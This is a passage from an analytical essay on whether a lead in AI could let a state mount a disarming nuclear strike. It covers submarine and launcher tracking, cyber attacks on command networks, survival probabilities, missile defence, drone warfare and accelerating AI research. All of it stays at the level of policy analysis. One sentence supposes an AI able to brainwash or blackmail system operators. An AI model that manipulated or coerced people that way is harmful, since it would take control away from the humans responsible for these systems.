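A submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles can stay underwater for months. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on such submarines. Winter-Levy gives several reasons they are hard to find. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Navies search for them mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts, and growing commercial ship traffic adds to the background noise.

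An attacker would need to detect every submarine on patrol, follow each one without losing it, and destroy them all at the same time. AI could help with detection by combining faint signals from many instruments, such as sonar, satellites, and sensors that register how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes two kinds of satellite sensor that might detect submarines. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, can in some conditions detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Since both would reveal a submarine only from time to time, Pimpale thinks the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow it.

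Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take enormous numbers of drones, and most of today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. Some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose many of its cities.

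Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on a historical example of a large lead in tracking. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at following Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. The Soviet navy was also slow to adapt. Even with this wide lead in sensing and quieting technology, the United States never came close to the threshold for a disarming strike, which was the ability to destroy all the Soviet submarines at once.

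Winter-Levy also cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. That forecast depends largely on how much research is done in those 20 years. Pruet and colleagues, in the OpenAI paper on international security, imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first deploys, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what had been expected for the end of that submarine's service life.

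Those figures imply that the submarine would retire in about 2080. If research ran ten times faster from 2030, sensing technology that would otherwise have arrived in 2080 would arrive in 2035. A navy can't redesign and replace a fleet in five years. If Stefanick's 20 years assumed research at the ordinary pace, the same acceleration would shorten them to two.

Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. Even a century of research might not make submarines detectable, because the signals may be too weak at any useful distance. Faster research would then only establish that sooner. Ocean trials and satellite launches also take time, however fast the analysis is. Still, the example shows how quickly an attacker might approach a threshold that stays almost fixed because submarines are replaced slowly.

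### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which drive between hiding places under bridges, in tunnels or beneath camouflage netting. Their crews can move at night or under heavy cloud. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, says the side hiding its weapons has usually beaten the side looking for them.

AI may help more in finding launchers on land than submarines at sea. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and sorting through them is the kind of pattern recognition that AI already does well. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a developer would have pictures to train a model on. The radar satellites that look for submarine wakes could also search roads through cloud and darkness.

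*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports an older estimate that tracking launchers in real time would require satellites to pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft watching from a distance. Under the estimate's assumptions, this would be enough even if the launchers' crews used deception.

If a missile is fired 24 minutes after the last satellite image and takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could by then be 45 kilometres from where the image showed it. An attacker relying on that image alone might have to search, or bombard, everything within that distance. Drones that kept the launcher in view would remove most of this uncertainty, and so would faster missiles. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low, flat path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while the launcher could move only about 8 kilometres.

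The size of the search area matters because most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards it with a limited number of nuclear warheads. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area by orders of magnitude. The rival could enlarge it again, without AI, by driving its launchers faster. If they can leave the roads, doubling their speed quadruples the area. Lalwani adds that in a crisis a state could shoot down satellites and move its launchers unseen, although that would be very provocative.

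Use time could be much shorter for launchers than for submarines. An attacker that already has the images might need only better software to read them, whereas filling an ocean with drones would take years. Better software is also easier to keep secret, so a rival may not notice that someone has learned to find its launchers, and may not start to respond. Destroying the launchers wouldn't disarm Russia or China, because both have other nuclear weapons.

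### Disabling command and control

A nuclear command network detects attacks, lets leaders confer and carries their orders to the forces. If it failed completely, an attacker might not have to find every weapon.

The American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command posts. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so using AI to locate one would not help destroy it. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to help, because such an attack might interrupt orders or blind early-warning systems without destroying anything.

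The attacker would first have to break into networks that are probably among the best protected in the world. It would probably need to stay undetected until the day of the strike, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would then have to disable several networks at once, since states deliberately use different software and radio frequencies. Some of the equipment may not be digital.

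Even an attack that completely cut communications with a rival's nuclear forces would probably succeed only temporarily, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. Some forces might also retaliate without receiving an order. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. It may contain instructions to fire. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

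*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes very advanced AI seriously, proposes a more modest use for an attack on the network. Delaying the rival's decision by minutes or hours would give the attacker time to hunt for weapons it had missed, so the attacker would no longer need to destroy everything at once.

### How many warheads would survive

Let n be the number of targets and p the chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is pⁿ. Take a rival with 60 warheads hidden well enough to have a chance of surviving. If the attacker destroys each with probability 0.95, the chance of destroying them all is

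0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or about 5 percent, and on average three warheads survive. For a 90 percent chance that none survives, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.998 for each.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 3 | All of 60 | All of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 97% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Given these figures, impressive progress in tracking might change very little. An attacker that raised its success rate per warhead from 80 to 95 percent would still almost certainly suffer retaliation. A much smaller improvement, from 95 to 99.8 percent, would raise its chance of complete success from about 5 to about 89 percent. Steady improvement in AI could therefore produce something close to a sudden threshold.

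But real warheads don't survive or fail independently. If the 60 warheads sit on three submarines, 20 on each, the attacker has only three targets. With a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, it has an 86 percent chance of destroying all 60 warheads. The chance of destroying any one warhead is still 95 percent and the average number of survivors is still three, but when the attack fails, at least 20 warheads survive. If only the 95 percent chance for each warhead is known, the chance of complete success could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent.

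A disabled command network is a common failure of a more extreme kind, because it stops all 60 warheads at once. Let c be the chance that the attacker disables the network for good. The chance of no retaliation is then

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

With c at 0.9, p at 0.95 and n at 60, this comes to just over 90 percent. One successful operation has the same effect as raising the chance for every warhead to 0.998.

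If the network is down for only an hour, the benefit is smaller but still large. Suppose the delay gives the attacker a second independent attempt on each warhead that survived the first. The chance of destroying any one warhead rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and the chance of destroying all 60 rises from 5 to 86 percent. But the second attempt probably wouldn't be independent. A submarine that escaped because the attacker mistook a decoy for it is likely to escape again for the same reason.

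Failures with a common cause can hurt the attacker too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an undetected deception by the rival spoils the whole attack. The chance of complete success then can't exceed 90 percent, however good the sensors and missiles are.

The calculation also assumes that a single surviving warhead is too many. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over this assumption. Most academic theorists think a strike that destroys 90 percent of an arsenal is practically worthless, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the 60-warhead example, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one has a 92 percent chance that no more than five survive. A government prepared to accept five nuclear explosions on its territory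 would already have reached its threshold. The level at which a disarming strike becomes possible therefore depends partly on how much damage a government will accept, which is a political judgment that no improvement in AI will settle.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

Fearon argues that AI won't give any state high confidence in a disarming strike against well-arranged nuclear forces. Thousands of steps would have to go right, involving sensors, missiles and the people in between. Replacing those people with automation would add more hardware and software that could fail. He can't see how any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation that has so many uncertain steps and that nobody has ever carried out. AI might produce better simulations, but the attacker would have great difficulty telling whether they were better or just misleading.

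Winter-Levy and Lalwani treat testing as a central problem. An attacker can't practise destroying all of a rival's submarines, and it can't test malware on the rival's real command network, because that might look like the start of a nuclear war. It can build a copy of the network, but the copy will be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of systems the rival keeps secret. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe the claim and risk losing the country's cities if it were wrong.

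An attacker would need about 1,500 successes in a row to be 95 percent sure, from trials alone, that its method destroys each target at least 99.8 percent of the time. Even one such trial on a rival's submarine would be an act of war.

Parts of the operation can be tested, which weakens the objection somewhat. A navy can try its sensors on its own submarines, or follow a rival's submarine in peacetime and check the track when the submarine returns to port. Years of correct tracks would be real evidence, and a government might come to trust it. But the tracks would come from ordinary patrols, and the rival may be saving its best decoys and tactics for a crisis. The tracks also wouldn't show whether the rival had weapons the attacker didn't know about.

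Fearon also argues that the rival will adapt. It can build more decoys, keep bombers in the air or move submarines into lakes such as Baikal and Qinghai, beyond the reach of a hostile navy. It can also hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of worries about American missile defences. An attack plan that covers every submarine and launcher could therefore still fail.

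Fearon accepts that AI may improve a state's chances in a first strike if the rival's forces stay as they are. He still thinks a deliberate attempt is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk. These arguments rest on reasoning about the strategic situation, with some support from Cold War history. Nobody has direct evidence of how well a disarming strike would work, with or without AI.

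### The reply from superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence soon think such arguments wrongly assume that today's difficulties will persist in a very different world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived earlier inventions largely because they came slowly. If the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. An AI that did military research could put one state years, decades or even centuries ahead of another. The rival's countermeasures might then be as outdated as the Soviet bombers would have been against that missile.

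Pimpale makes a more specific case that doesn't depend on an AI with unimaginable powers. He thinks meeting the requirements for a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. AI could take over most of the design, engineering and paperwork that make satellites and missiles costly, and by the mid-2030s it might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford large constellations of tracking satellites and other projects that governments have considered and dropped, while its rival still paid the old prices. His estimate rests partly on the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending. Those figures support the claim that much of the cost is office work, but they aren't evidence that AI can do that work or that the resulting satellites could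 find submarines.

Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to weaken the moral barrier to striking. An attacker that could hit within metres of its target could use much smaller warheads with little or no fallout, and he suggests deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands. But to use smaller warheads, the attacker would need to know its targets' positions more exactly, so they would help least against submarines it had only roughly located.

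Fearon answers the broader claim by arguing that if we credit a future AI with any power that physics allows, there is no defence against it and no point in discussing policy. He prefers to look for things that no AI could do. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. A submarine captain can also make a course unpredictable by choosing it at random, but a sensor that can detect the submarine will find it on any course.

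Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues from theoretical computer science that the attacker's central task, combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture, may be computationally intractable even for quantum computers. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Intractability results often concern the hardest versions of a problem, but an attacker has to solve only the version its rival presents. Geist would reply that the rival can keep making that version harder by adding decoys.

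The two sides disagree less about a very fast intelligence explosion than it first appears. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there may be "windows of vulnerability" in which a strike is feasible. Even then, he expects political and institutional delays, because a government would still have to change its plans and convince itself that the AI was right. Lalwani says a fast takeoff could change the calculation and governments should prepare for it even if they think it improbable.

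### Countermeasures without equal AI

Many countermeasures are old and simple. A state can put netting over roads, build dummy trucks, print random code tables for its commanders and write letters of last resort without any AI. Winter-Levy emphasises that defending states often don't need to be at the technological frontier. They can start as soon as they become worried, so a leader counting on a lag of several months could find its rival had already finished responding.

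Simple measures vary in how well they keep working as the leader's AI improves. A bunker 700 metres down still works because its protection doesn't depend on staying hidden. An *air gap*, a physical separation from outside networks, also works well, though not perfectly. Fearon concedes that he doesn't know what could be done against an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the system's operators. A submarine in a well-guarded lake would be hard for an enemy navy to reach, but missiles might still hit it if the attacker could work out its position.

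How well decoys work depends much more on the gap between the two sides. Suppose a rival has 60 launchers and 540 dummies, and the attacker has 300 warheads. If the attacker can't tell them apart, it can hit only half of the 600, and about 30 real launchers escape. Now suppose better AI correctly rejects 90 percent of the dummies. That leaves 54 dummies and 60 launchers, and the attacker has more than enough warheads for all 114. But it must also almost never mistake a real launcher for a dummy. Even a 1 percent error rate leaves a 45 percent chance that at least one launcher escapes.

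The rival can respond with better decoys, and AI might help it design them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view that AI may improve deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". The rival has an advantage because it decides what its launchers look like and can change them without warning, so it might keep them hidden even with somewhat weaker AI. Without comparable AI, it would have to hope that its existing decoys still fooled a detection system that kept improving.

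In the earlier formula for a moving threshold, N = a + kR, simple countermeasures raise the fixed part, a. This is a one-time increase that the leader may eventually overcome. If the rival has strong AI of its own, k is also positive, so the level the leader needs (N) keeps rising as the rival's own level (R) rises. A disarming strike then looks less like a pure threshold and more like a gap advantage that the leader could turn into a permanent gain if the gap ever became wide enough.

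Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs. A lagging state can build more silos, submarines and launchers. This would work for a while, because the leader would have to expand its own forces to match. But if each new silo costs the rival more than it costs the leader to neutralise it, the rival eventually runs out of money. Pimpale's argument is about a large lead in AI, and it gives little reason to expect a rival a few months behind to lose its deterrent, since that rival's costs would soon fall as well.

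*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies the same reasoning to particular countries. It argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time that deterrence buys to strengthen its forces. Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will decline economically until its government becomes vulnerable to collapse. Smaller nuclear powers would, according to the essay, be significantly easier to disarm. These are one essayist's judgements, without a model behind them, but they suggest that a large arsenal like Russia's, which offers protection now, may matter less than an AI industry like China's for whether a country can still retaliate in twenty years.

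The quickest countermeasures need neither new hardware nor advanced AI. A state that fears for its arsenal can decide to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or give lower-ranking officers the authority to fire. Both make a disarming strike harder within days, but they also make accidental war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states which fear losing their weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signals seriously. Horowitz (2026) expects that nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike forces will be more likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. A leader that comes close to the threshold without crossing it may face a rival that can still retaliate and is much more likely to do so by mistake.

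## Case: missile defences and other weapons that must be built

An AI crosses one threshold when it can design a working missile interceptor. Its owner gains nothing until reaching a second threshold, which is having enough interceptors to stop the missiles that might arrive. Design work, testing, production and training lie between the two. The thresholds almost coincide for a cyber attack, because software costs nothing to copy, but they may be years apart for a physical weapon, and all of those years count as use time.

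Hendrycks and colleagues list several "superweapons" that AI might make possible. Their examples of subnuclear weapons are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Others would weaken nuclear deterrence by exposing submarines and mobile launchers, hiding an attacker's intentions behind elaborate deceptions, or stopping missiles in flight. They also allow for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The one-paragraph list gives no build times. The cyberweapon, the deceptions and perhaps the search for launchers could run mostly on software, but somebody would have to manufacture and deploy the rest.

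### How many interceptors are enough

The missile defence on the list is a system that "eliminates an adversary's ability to strike back". Take a rival with 600 warheads and an interceptor that destroys its target 90 percent of the time. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the leader needs the following numbers:

| Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Chance that no warhead gets through |
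|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1,800 | 55% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 94% |

The figures are invented, and real interceptors would often fail together, but the table shows that a good design achieves little by itself. With 1,200 excellent interceptors, the leader would still almost certainly lose a city. A factory that makes 200 a year would take twelve years to build 2,400.

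The rival can also raise the number of interceptors the leader needs. The leader needs four more for each extra warhead, and four more for each decoy it can't distinguish from a warhead. With a better interceptor that succeeded 99 percent of the time, the leader would need only two per warhead. It would also need far fewer interceptors if it had already destroyed most of the rival's nuclear forces on the ground. Against 30 surviving warheads, 90 of the original interceptors would give it a 97 percent chance of stopping them all.

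### A use time of years

Suppose the leader needs 24 months to design the system, 18 to test it, 36 to produce it and 6 to train the crews. The rival's AI reaches the same level 4 months after the leader's, and the rival then needs 36 months to build enough extra missiles and decoys to overwhelm the defence. These durations are also invented. The rival's countermeasures are ready in month 40 and the leader's defence in month 84, so the leader finishes 44 months too late. The leader would finish first only if the rival's AI lagged by more than four years.

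Building the same weapon would help the rival less. If the rival started its own missile defence in month 4 and worked at the same pace, it would finish in month 88, and for four months only the leader would have one. A rival a few months behind is safe from a weapon that takes years to build only if it can counter the weapon faster than the leader can build it. Building more missiles may be fast enough, because a nuclear state already knows how to make them.

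The rival may not even need to wait for parity. The leader can test its interceptors against its own missiles, but test launches are hard to hide. In this example the launches begin in month 24, which leaves a rival with much weaker AI 60 months to respond.

For drones, no fixed number is enough, because what matters is how many a state has compared with its enemy and how good they are. If each state makes 10,000 a month and the rival starts four months late, the leader stays 40,000 ahead, but its relative advantage shrinks:

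| Month | Leader's drones | Rival's drones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 240,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 480,000 | 440,000 | 1.1 |

The ratio is most favourable early on, when the leader has few drones and its troops have had little practice with them.

Most of the leader's use time for drones may have nothing to do with AI. To use autonomous drones well, an army would have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that making them in large numbers would require a huge expansion of manufacturing, and non-Chinese components that don't yet exist. If the United States led China in AI, China could therefore lengthen American use time by refusing to sell parts, however far behind its own models were.

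### The Lanchester square law

Estimates of how much better the leader's weapons must be to beat a larger force usually start from a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the First World War. In his model, as the US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains it, a force twice as large was once twice as powerful, but machine guns and artillery made it four times as deadly.

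Let A and B be the numbers of weapons on the two sides, and let u and v be their quality, meaning the rate at which each weapon destroys enemy ones. Side A then loses weapons at the rate vB, and side B at the rate uA. It follows that

uA² − vB²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A still has weapons when side B has none. The fighting strength of each side is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

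A threefold advantage in numbers then offsets a ninefold advantage in quality. One aircraft of quality 9 has a strength of 9 × 1² = 9, and three aircraft of quality 1 have a strength of 1 × 3² = 9. Four aircraft of quality 1 have a strength of 1 × 4² = 16, so they beat the one of quality 9.

In RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues compare Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with the American P-51D Mustang. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they estimate that the Me 262 was about nine times as lethal as the Mustang in 1945, but that three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to overcome it. They suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage any side can get against a sophisticated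 opponent.

ScienceBlog also describes a battle between 300 superb autonomous jets and 950 cheaper drones, again with a quality ratio of nine. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The jets destroy about 646 drones, or about two each. More than three drones are shooting at each jet, and the jets would do much better against equal numbers.

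Large numbers of aircraft have always been expensive, but the RAND team thinks AI changes that. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At those prices, the winning force of 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, which is two-thirds of the price of 300 jets if those jets cost as much as J-20s.

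This result depends heavily on the square law, which assumes that every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. If each can fight only one opponent at a time, strength is simply quality times numbers. The jets would then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would destroy all the drones while losing about 106 jets. Matching the jets would take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the jets. Real air combat may be closer to this second case, since records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War don't fit the square law. RAND's figures are therefore stronger evidence that drones are becoming cheap than that a threefold advantage in numbers will cancel a ninefold advantage in quality.

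In what it calls a preliminary assessment, the RAND team concludes that American forces should use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, resilient networks and "mission command", in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND paper, expect that large quantities of cheap, expendable drones could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces. But *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the American defence research group CSBA, calls the Pentagon's drone programmes a bet on one side of a long dispute over cheap versus advanced weapons.

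Quality is the part of this formula that an AI leader's rival can match fastest. If the leader's software makes each drone twice as effective, the square law implies that a rival with 42 percent more drones still wins. Once its AI catches up, the rival can install better software in drones it has already built, and the leader's advantage in quality may vanish within weeks. The leader would keep an advantage in numbers for longer, until the rival had built more factories.

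### Electricity and the slow spread of inventions

A state that has enough of a new weapon may still take years to use it well. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that keeps improving, spreads to almost every activity and works best alongside other inventions. They argue that such technologies transform armed forces profoundly but slowly, through many applications and through rising productivity across the economy.

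Industry began using electric power from dynamos in the 1870s, but it did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and made large gains only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Military uses also accumulated gradually, from searchlights and telegraphs to instruments that let a ship fire all its guns together. By 1914 only about half the British battle fleet had those instruments.

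This history is why Ding and Dafoe doubt that AI will bring quick military dominance. A general who adds AI to an unchanged army may be like the factory owner with one large motor. The analogy has a weakness, though, because electricity couldn't redesign the factory. An AI that can do the work of engineers and staff officers might plan the army's reorganisation, although people would still have to approve it and learn new jobs.

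Ding and Dafoe also give a reason to doubt that parity will protect the rival. They argue that an army benefits from a general-purpose technology only if it can draw on a strong civilian base of engineers, companies and infrastructure in that technology. Other scholars expect such technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electricity fully. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A state could likewise have an AI model as good as the leader's but be decades behind in using it, which in the timing test means a short lag and a very long response time.

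### How opponents adapt

The leader's enemies will also change how they fight. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a political scientist's essay for Perry World House (Weisiger 2025), argues that this makes easy victories unlikely even for an army with much better AI. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so no plan works against everything they might do. Even Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940, which looks brilliant in retrospect, could have failed, because the French and British could have surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might find the best available plan, but that plan would still be risky.

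Weisiger applies the same reasoning to speed. Drone swarms that react faster than people could overwhelm a local defence at first, but in Ukraine both sides answered drones with jammers and simple netting. Anything that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army must keep replacing its best weapons. How quickly it can do so limits what its AI can achieve. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* similarly warns that rivals who develop countermeasures and manufacture faster would leave the United States with "shrinking windows of superiority".

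An army can hang netting within days, even if its AI is weak. Weisiger still expects a large gap between armies that use AI well and those unprepared for modern war, citing the defeat of Iraq's army more than twenty years ago. He expects smaller gains against an advanced army that lacks the most capable AI, and concludes that a state will gain comparatively little from having it first.

His evidence is all historical, from cases where people designed the weapons on both sides. Soldiers in Ukraine have adapted quickly to new drones arriving every few months, but we can't infer from this whether they could keep up if far better ones arrived every week.

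### If AI speeds up the factories too

People who expect superintelligence reply that production won't stay slow. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Pimpale's argument about cheaper weapons also assumes that AI takes over much of the design and engineering.

In the missile-defence example, speeding up design alone would still leave the leader too late. If AI made design ten times faster, that stage would take 2.4 months instead of 24, and the total would fall from 84 months to about 62. The rival's countermeasures would still be ready in month 40. To finish before then, the leader must also shorten testing, production or training, which involve launching real missiles, making parts and teaching crews.

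Now let AI speed up everything on both sides by a factor s, with the lag still at 4 months. The leader finishes in time if

84/s < 4 + 36/s,

which is true when s is greater than 12. At exactly 12, the leader needs 7 months, and the rival's countermeasures are also ready in month 7. At 24, the leader finishes in month 3.5, before the rival even reaches parity. Long production times protect a rival that is a few months behind, but a general acceleration removes that protection while treating both sides equally. It makes a lead of four months worth more because everything else takes less time.

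The rival is in much more danger if only the leader's factories speed up. Suppose the leader has enough robots to cut production from 36 months to 3, and AI cuts design to 2 months, testing to 6 and training to 2. The leader then needs 13 months in total, while a rival without such factories still needs 36 to respond. Even a rival that reached the same level of AI on the same day would be too late. A state that already has many more ordinary factories than its rival could gain a similar advantage without any robots.

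Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI will soon allow such rapid manufacturing, because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. If the leader first has to spend two years building the robot factories, it finishes in month 37, only three months before the rival's countermeasures are ready. The leader keeps even that margin only if the rival hasn't spent those two years building robot factories of its own.

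## Case: AI that speeds up AI research

A general speed-up could well begin in AI research, and it would make a lead of a few months more valuable. Researchers do most of this work on computers, they can check many of the results quickly, and the companies that could automate it already build the AI. The first developer whose AI can do this research crosses a threshold and then makes faster progress. A lead that was too small to matter could then grow large enough to matter for cyber attack, weapons design or military planning.

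### A workforce that improves itself

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that it need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme where capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which is closer to how the term is used here.

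Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. To estimate how large that workforce could become, they start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's, the same computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ now.

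Twenty million automated researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries would soon run out. They would also have to share the computers on which they test ideas. Some tasks might still need people, and training a leading model can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers. How far the first developer pulls ahead depends on how much these obstacles slow its research.

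### Turning months into a gap

If capability doubles at a steady rate and the rival follows the leader's path, then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

The best-known doubling times come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its *task horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled about every 7 months, and since 2024 about every 3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the recent figure at 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. The formula turns these rates into the following ratios:

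| Doubling time | 1-month lag | 4-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 89 days | 1.3 | 2.6 | 17 |

The same lag in time leaves a rival further behind in capability when progress is faster. A rival four months behind has a task horizon two-thirds as long as the leader's at the slowest of these rates, and less than two-fifths as long at the fastest.

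Task horizon is a poor measure of power, though. If the leader's AI can complete 20-hour tasks half the time and the rival's can complete 10-hour tasks equally often, the leader isn't twice as strong. The difference could be decisive for a 15-hour break-in but nearly irrelevant for a two-hour one. The rival might also divide a long job into shorter ones or try more often. And because task horizon is measured largely on software tasks, it gives little information about whether an AI could do something like find a submarine.

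The ratio also depends on the choice of scale. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. For mathematical convenience, they define capability as the exponential of that score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, but it is implausible that the newer model makes its owner 2.7 times as powerful. The formula can show how the same lag matters more as progress speeds up, but not how large a ratio is enough to win a war.

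### When progress keeps accelerating

In an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take less time than the one before, so a fixed lag would cover more and more doublings. In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues model what might happen after AI takes over all AI research. In their model, the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

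Their model has only one developer. If a rival follows the same path four months behind, their figures imply this gap, with both starting from a software quality of 1:

| Month | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 13 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 128 | 13 | 10 |

The rival is exactly four months behind in every row, but by month 16 the leader's software is ten times as good as the rival's. Gan's scenario of two AI powers follows the same pattern.

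The table supports one part of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the claim that the gap grows once AI does the research. The doctrine also holds that the gap becomes insurmountable, but that depends on what happens when growth ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects any such growth to reach some limit, just as exponential growth often turns out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve.

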